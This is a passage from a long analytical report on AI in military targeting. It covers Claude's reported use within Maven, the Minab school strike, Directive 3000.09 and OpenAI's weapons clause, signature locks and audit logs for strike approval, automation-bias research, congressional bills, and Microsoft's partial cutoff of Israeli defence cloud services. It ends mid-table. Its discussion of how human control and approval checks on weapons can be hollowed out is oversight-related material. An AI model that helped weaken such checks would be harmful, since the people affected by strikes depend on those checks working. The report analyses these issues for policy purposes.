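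Claude's answer has still removed 560 vehicles from consideration, and perhaps nobody will look at them again that night. It has also supplied the reasons the officer uses to judge the other 40. If 10 of those 40 are fuel trucks and all 6 vehicles the officer rejects are among those 10, aircraft will attack the remaining 4 fuel trucks, each of which a person approved individually. Claude's wording can matter as much as the order in which it lists the vehicles. An officer may treat a "probable launcher" differently from a "large vehicle, type uncertain", even though both phrases could describe the same blurred image.

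Paul Dean of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative made a similar point about decisions to use nuclear weapons. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, he said that ensuring a person takes part is not enough, because the question is how far AI affects that person's decision. Anthropic's policy barred taking the person out of the decision but did not regulate AI's effect on it. The company would have needed a different rule, such as a minimum review time or a ban on ranking targets, to cover the officer in the example.

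Anthropic also had very little leverage by the time the strikes began, one day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The department kept using Claude during the phase-out period. Responsible Statecraft reports that sources told the Washington Post the military would not give the model up until it had a replacement.

### The school in Minab

A Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran, according to Defense One. After the strike, the local news site Week in Worcester quoted a Pentagon logistics programmer who said the department had integrated "a Claude-based system" with many core operational decisions. Defense One said this gave the wrong idea of Claude's role, because Claude is only one part of Maven.

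By March, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation had found that the school building was once part of a neighbouring military base and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. Defense One, citing the New York Times for these findings, writes that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so the school became a target. The reported findings concern outdated information and include nothing that attributes the mistake to Maven or Claude.

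Defense One goes further and argues that Maven let the targeting process move faster than people could check it. This is plausible, but it is the article's own inference. The record had apparently been wrong for about a decade, so a slower process that relied on it might have made the same mistake. To support the argument, investigators would have to show that planners with more time would have checked the record against newer images.

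A language model could have passed the error along without causing it. If the database listed the building as part of the base, a model's summary probably would too, perhaps in confident prose that made the entry look more current than it was. Investigators would need the department's records of any prompts and outputs about the building to find out whether this happened in Minab.

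## The US directive on autonomous weapons, and who enforces the human decision

When Admiral Cooper said that people always decide whether to fire at a target, he was describing how his command worked. The Pentagon's general rule on autonomous weapons requires less than that. The rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is commonly called Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and binds every part of the department. OpenAI's contract relies on department policy to define what its model may not do with weapons, so the directive's wording largely determines how much the contract forbids.

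### What counts as autonomous

The directive separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may search for candidates, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

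The operator can select a "specific target group" as well as a single target. In the rocket-battery example, an officer might select vehicle 7 or the column of launchers now leaving the junction, and a drone that attacked only the vehicles he selected would be semi-autonomous. If he told the drone to attack any launcher of that model it found in the valley, the drone would be autonomous, because the directive doesn't treat a type of vehicle as a specific group.

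The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what the department intends them to do, so the same drone could fit both definitions. Just Security points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

The directive also covers only weapon systems, not unarmed platforms or other autonomous systems. A language model that ranks vehicles for an analyst would probably fall outside it, unless the department treated the model as part of a weapon. The directive exempts cyber capabilities too. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies cover cyber capabilities.

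### Judgment over force, without approval of each strike

Both kinds of weapon must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", as Liang (2026) also notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It also doesn't tie the judgment to a particular moment, so a commander can exercise it before launch by choosing the weapon, area, hours and kind of target.

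Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy's mobile radars. She studies a valley, learns that hardly anyone drives there at night, and at 1 a.m. launches twelve drones with orders to attack any radar of a certain model inside a 20-kilometre square for two hours. At 2:40 one of them finds a radar and destroys it, though nobody approved that particular strike and nobody may have known about it until afterwards. The strike could comply with the directive if the drones had passed their tests and the required reviews. They would also have to stay within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator.

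Under a rule that a human must approve each strike, the drone would instead have to send a picture at 2:40 and wait for an answer. If jamming blocked the link, it would have to leave the radar alone. Such a rule would ban the use of autonomous weapons as the directive defines them, whereas the directive allows their use under conditions.

The case for the looser standard is reasonable, but it weakens as the mission gets longer and the area larger. The commander spent hours on the valley, while an operator at 2:40 might have twenty seconds and a grainy image, so the commander's judgment could well be better. But it rests on what she knew at 1 a.m. If a flood elsewhere sends a bus convoy down the valley road at 2:30, her judgment is out of date, and only the drone's software can respond to the buses.

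### Tests, reviews and exceptions

The department has to test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. After later changes, it has to test again to confirm that the safety features still work. If a weapon depended on a language model, a new version of the model could count as such a change. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It doesn't aim for the lowest possible risk, which it notes a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything.

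Outsiders have only a partial view of how well the department does this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets are guidelines. But the directive requires monitoring for weapons, so anyone building one should know whether it will be monitored. The division that helps to teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

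An autonomous weapon normally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before it goes into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third official before development is the under secretary for research and engineering, a job Emil Michael held when he negotiated with Anthropic.

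Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships by shooting at incoming equipment, such as missiles and drones, rather than at people. For bases and crewed vessels, the exemption covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Michael's example of a laser that protects a sleeping base from hundreds of drones would probably qualify if someone stayed awake to supervise it. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are also exempt. All of these weapons must still meet the standard on human judgment.

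The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still meet the testing rules and the standard on human judgment, but senior officials from outside the programme no longer have to confirm that it does.

It is unclear how often the review has stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review under the 2012 directive. When Human Rights Watch asked in January 2023 whether any had, an official would not discuss individual systems. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help with reviews, and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it made the procedure clearer without imposing major new limits.

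Every member of that working group must be a federal employee or an active-duty service member. So under the directive, the same department builds the weapon, decides what level of human judgment is appropriate, grants the exceptions and checks compliance. A company that supplies an AI model has no part in the review.

### The rewrite that Trump ordered

The 2023 text may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put US troops and allies at risk. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force.

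No new version was publicly known by early December 2026. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the update quietly. The 2023 directive remains the latest public text and is the version OpenAI's contract cites.

### What OpenAI's clause forbids under this directive

OpenAI's clause on weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so its effect on a particular weapon depends on how the department has classified that weapon.

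| Weapon | What the 2023 directive requires | What the clause would then bar |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that the department fields as semi-autonomous | An operator selects each target or specific group | OpenAI's model choosing a target that no operator selected |
| A radar-hunting drone that passed senior review as autonomous | People can exercise "appropriate" judgment, perhaps only before launch | Possibly nothing, if a commander set the area and the hours |
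| A supervised gun or laser that defends a base | An operator can step in and stop it | At most, running it without a supervisor |

The clause restricts how the department can use the model in the first row. Commanders may not use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without specific approval, so department policy requires a human to select the target, and OpenAI could object if its model selected the target instead. But the department can move a drone from the first row to the second by approving it as autonomous. A use that the clause had barred would then become permissible, even if the drone, the model and the prompts all stayed the same.

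Even the second row is uncertain, because the clause refers to "human control" and the directive to "human judgment". OpenAI could argue that the directive requires some human control over every weapon. The department could answer that a commander who picks the valley and the hours has exercised that control. It could instead argue that judgment and control are different, in which case the clause might never apply to a properly approved autonomous weapon.

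OpenAI responds to the worry about changing rules by saying that its contract fixes the standards in force when it signed. The published excerpt attaches a date only to the testing requirement, so OpenAI's argument would be strongest if a new directive cut back testing, which was one of Gallego's concerns. But the 2023 directive never required a person to approve each strike, so fixing its standards does not create that requirement. Fixing them would also preserve the directive's exemptions and waiver.

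### An order and a lock

A military that wants a person to approve each strike can use operational human control, such as an order that an officer of a certain rank must approve every target, or technical human control, which builds the requirement into the weapon. With operational control alone, anyone who ignores the order risks punishment, but the weapon can still fire without approval.

A technical control can use a digital signature that the weapon checks before it fires. A chip on the officer's identity card computes the signature from a secret number stored on the card, the target's coordinates, the chosen weapon and an expiry time. The weapon holds a matching public number, which lets it check signatures but not produce them. If someone changes the coordinates after the officer approves them, or sends them after the expiry time, the check fails and the weapon doesn't fire.

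| | Order that an officer must approve | Release mechanism that needs a signed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who installs it | The commander | The weapon's manufacturer or the integrator, at the department's request |
| Who can inspect it | Superiors, military lawyers and inspectors | The department's testers, with help from the manufacturer |
| Who can remove it | The commander or a superior, with a new order | The department, by changing the software or its settings |
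| What happens if someone skips the approval | The weapon fires, and an investigation may follow | The weapon doesn't fire |

The mechanism protects against haste, mistakes and disobedience much better than an order does, but it protects less well against the military itself deciding to drop the requirement. Whoever issues the cards can give one to a computer program that signs every target automatically, and whoever configures the weapon can let one signature cover forty targets. Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when jamming cuts the link. If it aborts the attack, the enemy can disarm it with a jammer, so commanders will want a mode in which it can attack with an approval given before launch, or with no approval. Once that mode exists, whether a human makes the decision depends again on orders about when to use the mode.

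The directive relies on both kinds of control. Its design requirements include interfaces that operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but whether operators use them well depends on training and doctrine. The weapons Just Security describes are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy. They have operational control but no lock, so a new order could make them autonomous within minutes, even if it lacked the approval the directive requires.

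A model provider normally controls neither arrangement, because it doesn't command the officers or build the weapon. It could ask for a contract term that requires the customer to install a lock, but it would need the customer's help to inspect the lock.

It would be technically possible to go further and require the provider's signature before any weapon using its model could fire. Few militaries would accept this, and US policy now rules it out. Trump's June memorandum directs national-security agencies to ensure that no company has the ability to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that forces depend on. Requiring a signature from OpenAI or Anthropic would give the company that ability. More broadly, according to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command,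 not with outside regulators.

### What the logs would show

A release mechanism can record who signed each approval, for which target, when the proposal appeared on the screen, and when the person signed. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a short code that the software computes from the previous entry. Anyone who altered an entry would then have to recompute every later code, and an inspector who had kept a copy of the latest code would notice that it had changed.

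If the log shows that vehicle 7 appeared on the officer's screen at 14:02:10 and that he approved the attack at 14:02:13, an investigator would have good reason to ask what he did in those three seconds. He might have a good answer, such as having discussed the vehicle at a meeting that morning. The log proves that someone with the officer's card and code approved those coordinates, but it can't prove that the officer thought about them.

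These records would be far better evidence of downstream use than a provider's transcripts, because they describe the decision itself. But they would belong to the military, and on a classified network a provider would see them only if the military shared them.

### How people treat a machine's advice

A person can approve every strike and still decide very little if they accept the machine's advice instead of checking it, a tendency psychologists call "automation bias."

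Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this in a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one picture again without its mark, and had to say how it had been marked and whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers in most cases, and their accuracy dropped from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance. They weren't trained targeting staff, and they couldn't look at the marked picture again, so the result applies best to an officer who has little time and no second source.

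Professional knowledge gives only limited protection against a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the others, even though they were free to ignore the advice. Diagnosis differs from targeting, but in both, a specialist may have to decide whether to believe a language model's fluent explanation.

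In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Good training might therefore reduce over-reliance, though the trial in Pakistan suggests that an ordinary course isn't enough.

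Reviewers can also miss problems that the software fails to flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put students in a flight simulator and gave some of them a computer that warned of problems very reliably. Students with the computer noticed only 59 percent of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97 percent of those events. An officer reviewing a list of proposed targets is in a similar position if the software hasn't flagged the ambulance beside vehicle 7.

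These experiments measure a tendency under particular conditions, so they can't provide an error rate for Maven or any other military system. But they give a reason to doubt that adding a person to the process automatically adds a check.

### Ten reviewers and 1,000 targets

The time available matters at least as much as the psychology. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day, about the number US forces reportedly struck on the first day in Iran, and ten reviewers each work one 12-hour shift. Their combined 120 hours would allow 7.2 minutes for each target.

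That might be enough for a tank alone in a desert. But suppose a proper check takes 10 minutes: two to watch the footage, one to search the no-strike list, four to compare other reports and three for a legal question. The reviewers could then finish 720 targets, leaving 280 unreviewed at the end of the day. The commander could wait or bring in four more reviewers. She could also shorten the check to 7 minutes, perhaps by dropping the legal question unless the software flags one, and a human would still approve every strike.

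An average also overstates the time available for each proposal during busy hours. If five reviewers are on duty at a time and 300 of the proposals arrive within two hours, each proposal gets two minutes of review. Meals, handovers and fatigue reduce that time further. Requiring two people to agree on each target would halve the time each reviewer has, unless extra staff did the second review.

The calculation applies mainly to targets that appear and move during the fighting, such as launchers, because staff can examine a bridge or a bunker weeks before a war begins. Commanders also want speed most when the target is moving.

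### When approval changes almost nothing

Some critics argue that a 99 percent autonomous system with a person clicking at the end may differ little from one with no person at all. Whether they are right depends on which of the system's proposals the person rejects.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. Without human review, the weapons would hit all 100 wrong targets. If reviewers approve 99 percent of the proposals, they reject 10. At best, all 10 are mistakes, and the weapons still hit 90 wrong targets. If tired reviewers reject proposals at random, only about one of the 10 will be a mistake, and the weapons will hit about 99 wrong targets. The critics are right in this case, because reviewers who approve so many proposals will leave most of the errors in place even at their best.

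Now suppose the software is better and only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. A 99 percent approval rate could then mean that the reviewers caught every mistake, or that they caught none and rejected 10 good targets. You can't distinguish careful reviewers from people who click through the list by the approval rate alone.

The military could test whether human reviewers catch bad proposals by adding some it knows are false, with a lock that prevents any weapon from acting on them. Reviewers who reject 45 out of 50 false targets are doing a useful job, but if they reject only 5, the human decision is mostly a formality. Airport security services run a similar test when they project images of weapons onto X-ray screens. A provider could propose such a test in a contract, but only the military could run it, and the results would probably be secret.

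Even weak human review has some value. A person who approves nearly everything may still notice that the last six targets identified as launchers were all parked outside hospitals, and stop the whole process. Requiring approval also limits the number of attacks to what the staff can handle and makes a named officer answerable for each one. A full ban on autonomous weapons would keep those benefits, but it wouldn't guarantee that the officer had enough time or independent information to disagree with the machine's output.

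### Bills to put the standard into law

Congress could give the human decision a firmer basis than a directive, which the department can rewrite itself. Several members of Congress, mainly Democrats, introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2026, including Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. Liang traces the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted largely to a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8, rather than to Slotkin's, with substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

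The committee put this provision into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, which sets Pentagon policy, and finished the draft on June 10. The Republican majority accepted the provision into the base text. The Senate's bill is S. 4784, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

According to Liang, the provisions would write the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law and add detail. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and build a store of reports on failures and near misses. The existing review process would also become law. The only flat prohibition would bar AI from making the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

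This standard would be more demanding than the present one, but it still wouldn't require a person to approve each strike. A drone that chose its own targets would apparently meet the supervision requirement if an operator watched it and could stop it. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The provision on records may be the most useful one after delivery, because it would require the department to keep evidence that a provider lacks. Congress or an investigator could ask for those records, but Liang doesn't mention any right for a provider to see them.

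Enforcement would still need people. Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office must ensure that these systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The workload is likely to grow. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine its scattered drone programmes and plans for it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

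The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved on June 5 would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves more of the choices to the department. If the House version prevailed, the requirement for a human decision would stay in the directive, which the Secretary of War can change.

Neither version was law by mid-November. Negotiators still had to agree on a common text, and Congress had to pass it. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and the defence budget at the same time, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported. If Congress doesn't finish before the new members take over on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.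 Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed, who co-wrote the provisions, as next in line to chair the Senate committee, so he would be well placed to bring them back.

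## Israel's cloud contracts: discovering a use and withdrawing service afterwards

A military usually keeps the records of how it uses a system, but a company sometimes learns enough to act. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Journalists had reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service for storage, computing power and AI software. The case mostly concerns storage and surveillance rather than language models, but it is a rare example of a cloud provider withdrawing service from a military because of a use it had discovered.

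### The review that found nothing

Microsoft had reviewed its work for the ministry once before, after press reports worried its employees and the public. It interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding. On May 15, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. In the same post, Microsoft confirmed that the ministry bought cloud and AI services, including translation. Fortune described the post as apparently Microsoft's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war.

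Microsoft conceded that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, and that it couldn't see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. These limits don't explain what the review missed, because the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers. Microsoft could measure how much the ministry stored there, but staff at headquarters may not have known what the files were.

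*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, offers one explanation. It reports that some Microsoft engineers apparently knew the data included raw intelligence, and that staff in Israel appeared to understand its military purpose. None of this came out in the first review, perhaps because the best-informed employees disclosed the least to investigators. Deliberate concealment remains unproven, but interviews are a poor way to find a problem that the interviewees may have helped create.

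### What the journalists reported

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian published a joint investigation with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian. The reporters wrote that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli army, had moved recordings of millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank to a separate area of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit's own servers could hold only the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and its stated goal with Azure was to store "a million calls an hour".

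The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters couldn't tell how much of that data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft. Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the unit's recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

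Microsoft replied that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The leaked documents indicate that Unit 8200 told Microsoft it planned to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including top-secret material. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a supplier can know that a customer's files are secret without knowing what they contain. But one intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space, which the source said made it "pretty clear" what the files were.

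After publication, the Israeli army denied that Microsoft was helping it store or process data, or had ever done so. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own announcement seven weeks later.

### From storage bills to a breach of terms

Microsoft opened a second review on August 15 because, it said, the Guardian's report contained "additional and precise allegations". The law firm Covington & Burling led the review, with technical help from a consulting firm. The precision mattered because the reviewers had decided not to open the ministry's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers instead examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. They found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's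 report, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

Such records exist because a cloud company has to measure what each customer uses to bill for it. If an account's storage grew from 200 to 8,000 terabytes in a year, and the same account bought 50,000 hours of speech recognition a month, the host could infer that the customer held a lot of recorded speech. It couldn't infer whose speech it was, because a broadcaster's archive or a bank's customer-service calls could produce the same bill. If 40 customers had similar bills, the host would have no particular reason to suspect any of them.

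A newspaper report that names a military unit, a country and a type of file reduces the 40 candidates to one. Microsoft can then check the report against the bills. If the unit's account had held 5 terabytes, the report would have been wrong or badly exaggerated. Several thousand terabytes would make it much more credible. Emails might also show what the customer told Microsoft's engineers about the files, although Microsoft has not published the messages it relied on.

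Microsoft has stated its conclusion with varying degrees of confidence. Smith wrote only that the evidence supported "elements" of the reporting. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) went further and reported that the review had determined that the ministry's use helped to carry out mass surveillance. In a later statement, included in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*, Microsoft wrote that some of the ministry's use "violated our terms of service". Its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, returned to Smith's wording. Neither Smith's memo nor the final report addresses whether officers used the calls to choose targets, so the public evidence for that still comes from the journalists' sources.

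Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. The company hasn't published a reply. This procedure lets a host that won't look inside a customer's files act on strong suspicion and leave the customer to explain, but only if the contract allows the host to suspend service on that basis. Microsoft called its relationship with the ministry a standard commercial one, under terms that prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

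### Journalists, employees and shareholders

Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Some of the reporters' 11 interviewees worked at Microsoft, and the reporters also had internal company documents. Other employees had been protesting in public for months. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military* reports that the company fired five people over protests by the group No Azure for Apartheid. In July 2025, 60 investors also asked for a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse its AI. Microsoft therefore had reasons to look again besides the reporting, which gave it something specific to look for.

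Critics doubt that Microsoft needed a newspaper to discover the misuse. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) argues that years of reports on Israeli surveillance had given the company ample reason to examine this customer more closely. A July 2026 shareholder proposal, published by the social-justice group IPJC (2026), makes the related complaint that the Guardian, rather than Microsoft's own checks, had identified the misuse.

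Microsoft partly concedes the point in its final report. According to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026), the company closed its review in early June 2026 and promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts, with further reviews when a project or the political situation changes. Employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. Microsoft is also examining how it manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An engineer with an Israeli clearance may know what a military customer is doing but be forbidden to tell headquarters. OpenAI's cleared engineers could face the same difficulty at the Pentagon.

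In May 2026, the business newspaper Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, chief executive of Microsoft's Israeli office, was leaving after a separate internal review of the office's work with the defence establishment, and that Microsoft's French office would run the Israeli one for the time being. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, the review examined whether the office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft declined to comment on the reported review. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the final report omits the departures, and that what the files contained remains unknown because nobody examined them.

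### What stopped and what continued

Smith wrote that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services, but did not list them. *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, from Access Now and other rights organisations, complained that the company had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active.

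Much of Microsoft's work for the ministry evidently continued. Smith told employees that the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for Israel. In its final report, Microsoft still described itself as supplying the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. A host can withdraw service this selectively because it manages each account separately. It loses less business that way, and the customer's unrelated work goes on. But another unit in the same ministry could do similar work through an account that is still open, and Microsoft would have to notice it from bills and emails or wait for another leak.

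Even the partial suspension probably hurt both sides. Before the Gaza war, Microsoft estimated that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* cited a Globes report that the ministry was expected to renew its main Microsoft contracts later in 2026, but on a smaller scale, and that some defence work had already moved to Amazon and Google.

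### Where the recordings went

The recordings had apparently left the Netherlands before Microsoft disabled anything. According to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes of the data, which was hastily moved after the August article. The figure of 11,500 terabytes covered all the Israeli military data there. Sources thought the data might be going to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), but neither Amazon nor the army responded to questions. Access Now's letter includes an allegation that Microsoft helped transfer the data to Israel. Microsoft has said only that public reporting suggests the ministry planned to move it to a competitor. No published evidence establishes where the data ended up.

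Smith's announcement came 50 days after the article. Copying 8,000 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second would take about 74 days, so a customer who started on the day of the article would have copied about two thirds of the data by the time of the announcement. At 100 gigabits a second, copying all of it would take just over a week. If the army had no other copy, Microsoft might have kept much of the data out of the unit's reach by freezing the account on August 6. But it would have had to act on a newspaper report before checking it, and would then have been holding a government's secret intelligence against that government's will.

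An immediate freeze would not have undone earlier uses either. If officers had arrested or attacked someone because of a call they listened to in 2024, closing the account in 2025 could not change that, and any notes they had taken would be in the army's own files.

### Project Nimbus and the right to suspend

If the recordings did go to Amazon, they went to a company that had reportedly given up the right to withdraw service, which Microsoft had used. In April 2021, the Israeli government awarded Amazon and Google Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion (Avcioglu, 2026, *Protest disrupts Amazon CTO's AI summit presentation on Israel cloud contract*). Microsoft has separate contracts with Israel and is not part of Nimbus.

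The Nimbus contract is secret, but the Guardian obtained Israeli Finance Ministry documents that include a finalised version. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, an investigation by the same three news organisations republished in The Wire, reports that the contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks the companies' terms of service. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. According to the ministry's analysis, Israel may "make use of any service" unless it breaks Israeli law, infringes copyright or resells the technology.

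Israeli officials wanted these terms because they feared that pressure from employees, shareholders or foreign courts would lead the companies to cut Israel off. Microsoft faced such pressure in 2025. Amazon and Google can presumably still technically close an account on servers they run. But under the leaked terms they could not cite their usage policies to justify doing so, because, according to a government memo, they agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract. The investigation reports that they beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept such conditions.

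The companies have not confirmed this account. Google declined to discuss which demands it had accepted. Its spokesperson said the company had been "very clear" about the terms of service and acceptable-use policy that govern Nimbus, and that nothing had changed. The Intercept had reported in 2024 that an "adjusted" set of policies applies, so Google's answer could be accurate if it meant those. Swissinfo's *Google’s business dealings with Israel* reports that Google has also maintained that it does not sell its tools for military purposes, but several Israeli security sources told the investigation that the army had used Nimbus extensively. Amazon said that it does not discuss customers without their consent or "have visibility into their workloads". The Finance Ministry acknowledged that both companies had "stringent contractual obligations" but would not disclose them.

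The leaked terms also cover foreign court orders, which might require a company to hand over Israel's data and can forbid it to tell Israel. The contract reportedly requires the company to signal the order anyway by paying Israel a sum based on the foreign country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). The payment is due within 24 hours after the data is handed over, too late to prevent the disclosure, but Israel would learn that a foreign authority was investigating. Google called any suggestion that it evades its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality orders. Neither would say whether it had ever sent such a payment.

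In November 2026, the Guardian reported that the Israeli army had used Amazon's cloud in a way that resembles the Microsoft case. The Insider's *Израильская армия загрузила в облако Amazon 3,5 млн фотографий палестинцев*, a Russian-language summary, says the army uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 to analyse them with Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. Sources said soldiers used the pictures to recognise people at temporary checkpoints in Gaza. The army unit responsible worked in an isolated part of Amazon's cloud in Tel Aviv, which it had received under Nimbus. AWS again answered that it cannot see what data its customers store.

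According to Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026), a Cypriot article on the same investigation, the army had told Amazon about the face recognition. If that is right, Amazon didn't need to see into the army's account to learn of the use. It also had the servers, and since November it has had detailed outside reports. It apparently lacks Microsoft's contractual right to suspend service, although it may also not want to lose the customer.

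### How far the comparison with language models holds

Microsoft could suspend service because it ran the servers, its contract allowed it to, and outsiders supplied evidence that Microsoft would not collect itself. The provider of a language model would need the same three things. Anthropic could not shut down the Pentagon's copies of Claude. OpenAI says it may end its agreement over a breach, but it would first need evidence of one.

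Account records could help here too, because a sudden rise in requests from one military unit, day and night, would be as noticeable as a sudden rise in storage. But the two services differ in where a violation would be visible and how much the customer can keep.

| | Stored phone recordings | Transcripts and translations from a cloud AI service | A ranking of vehicles from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
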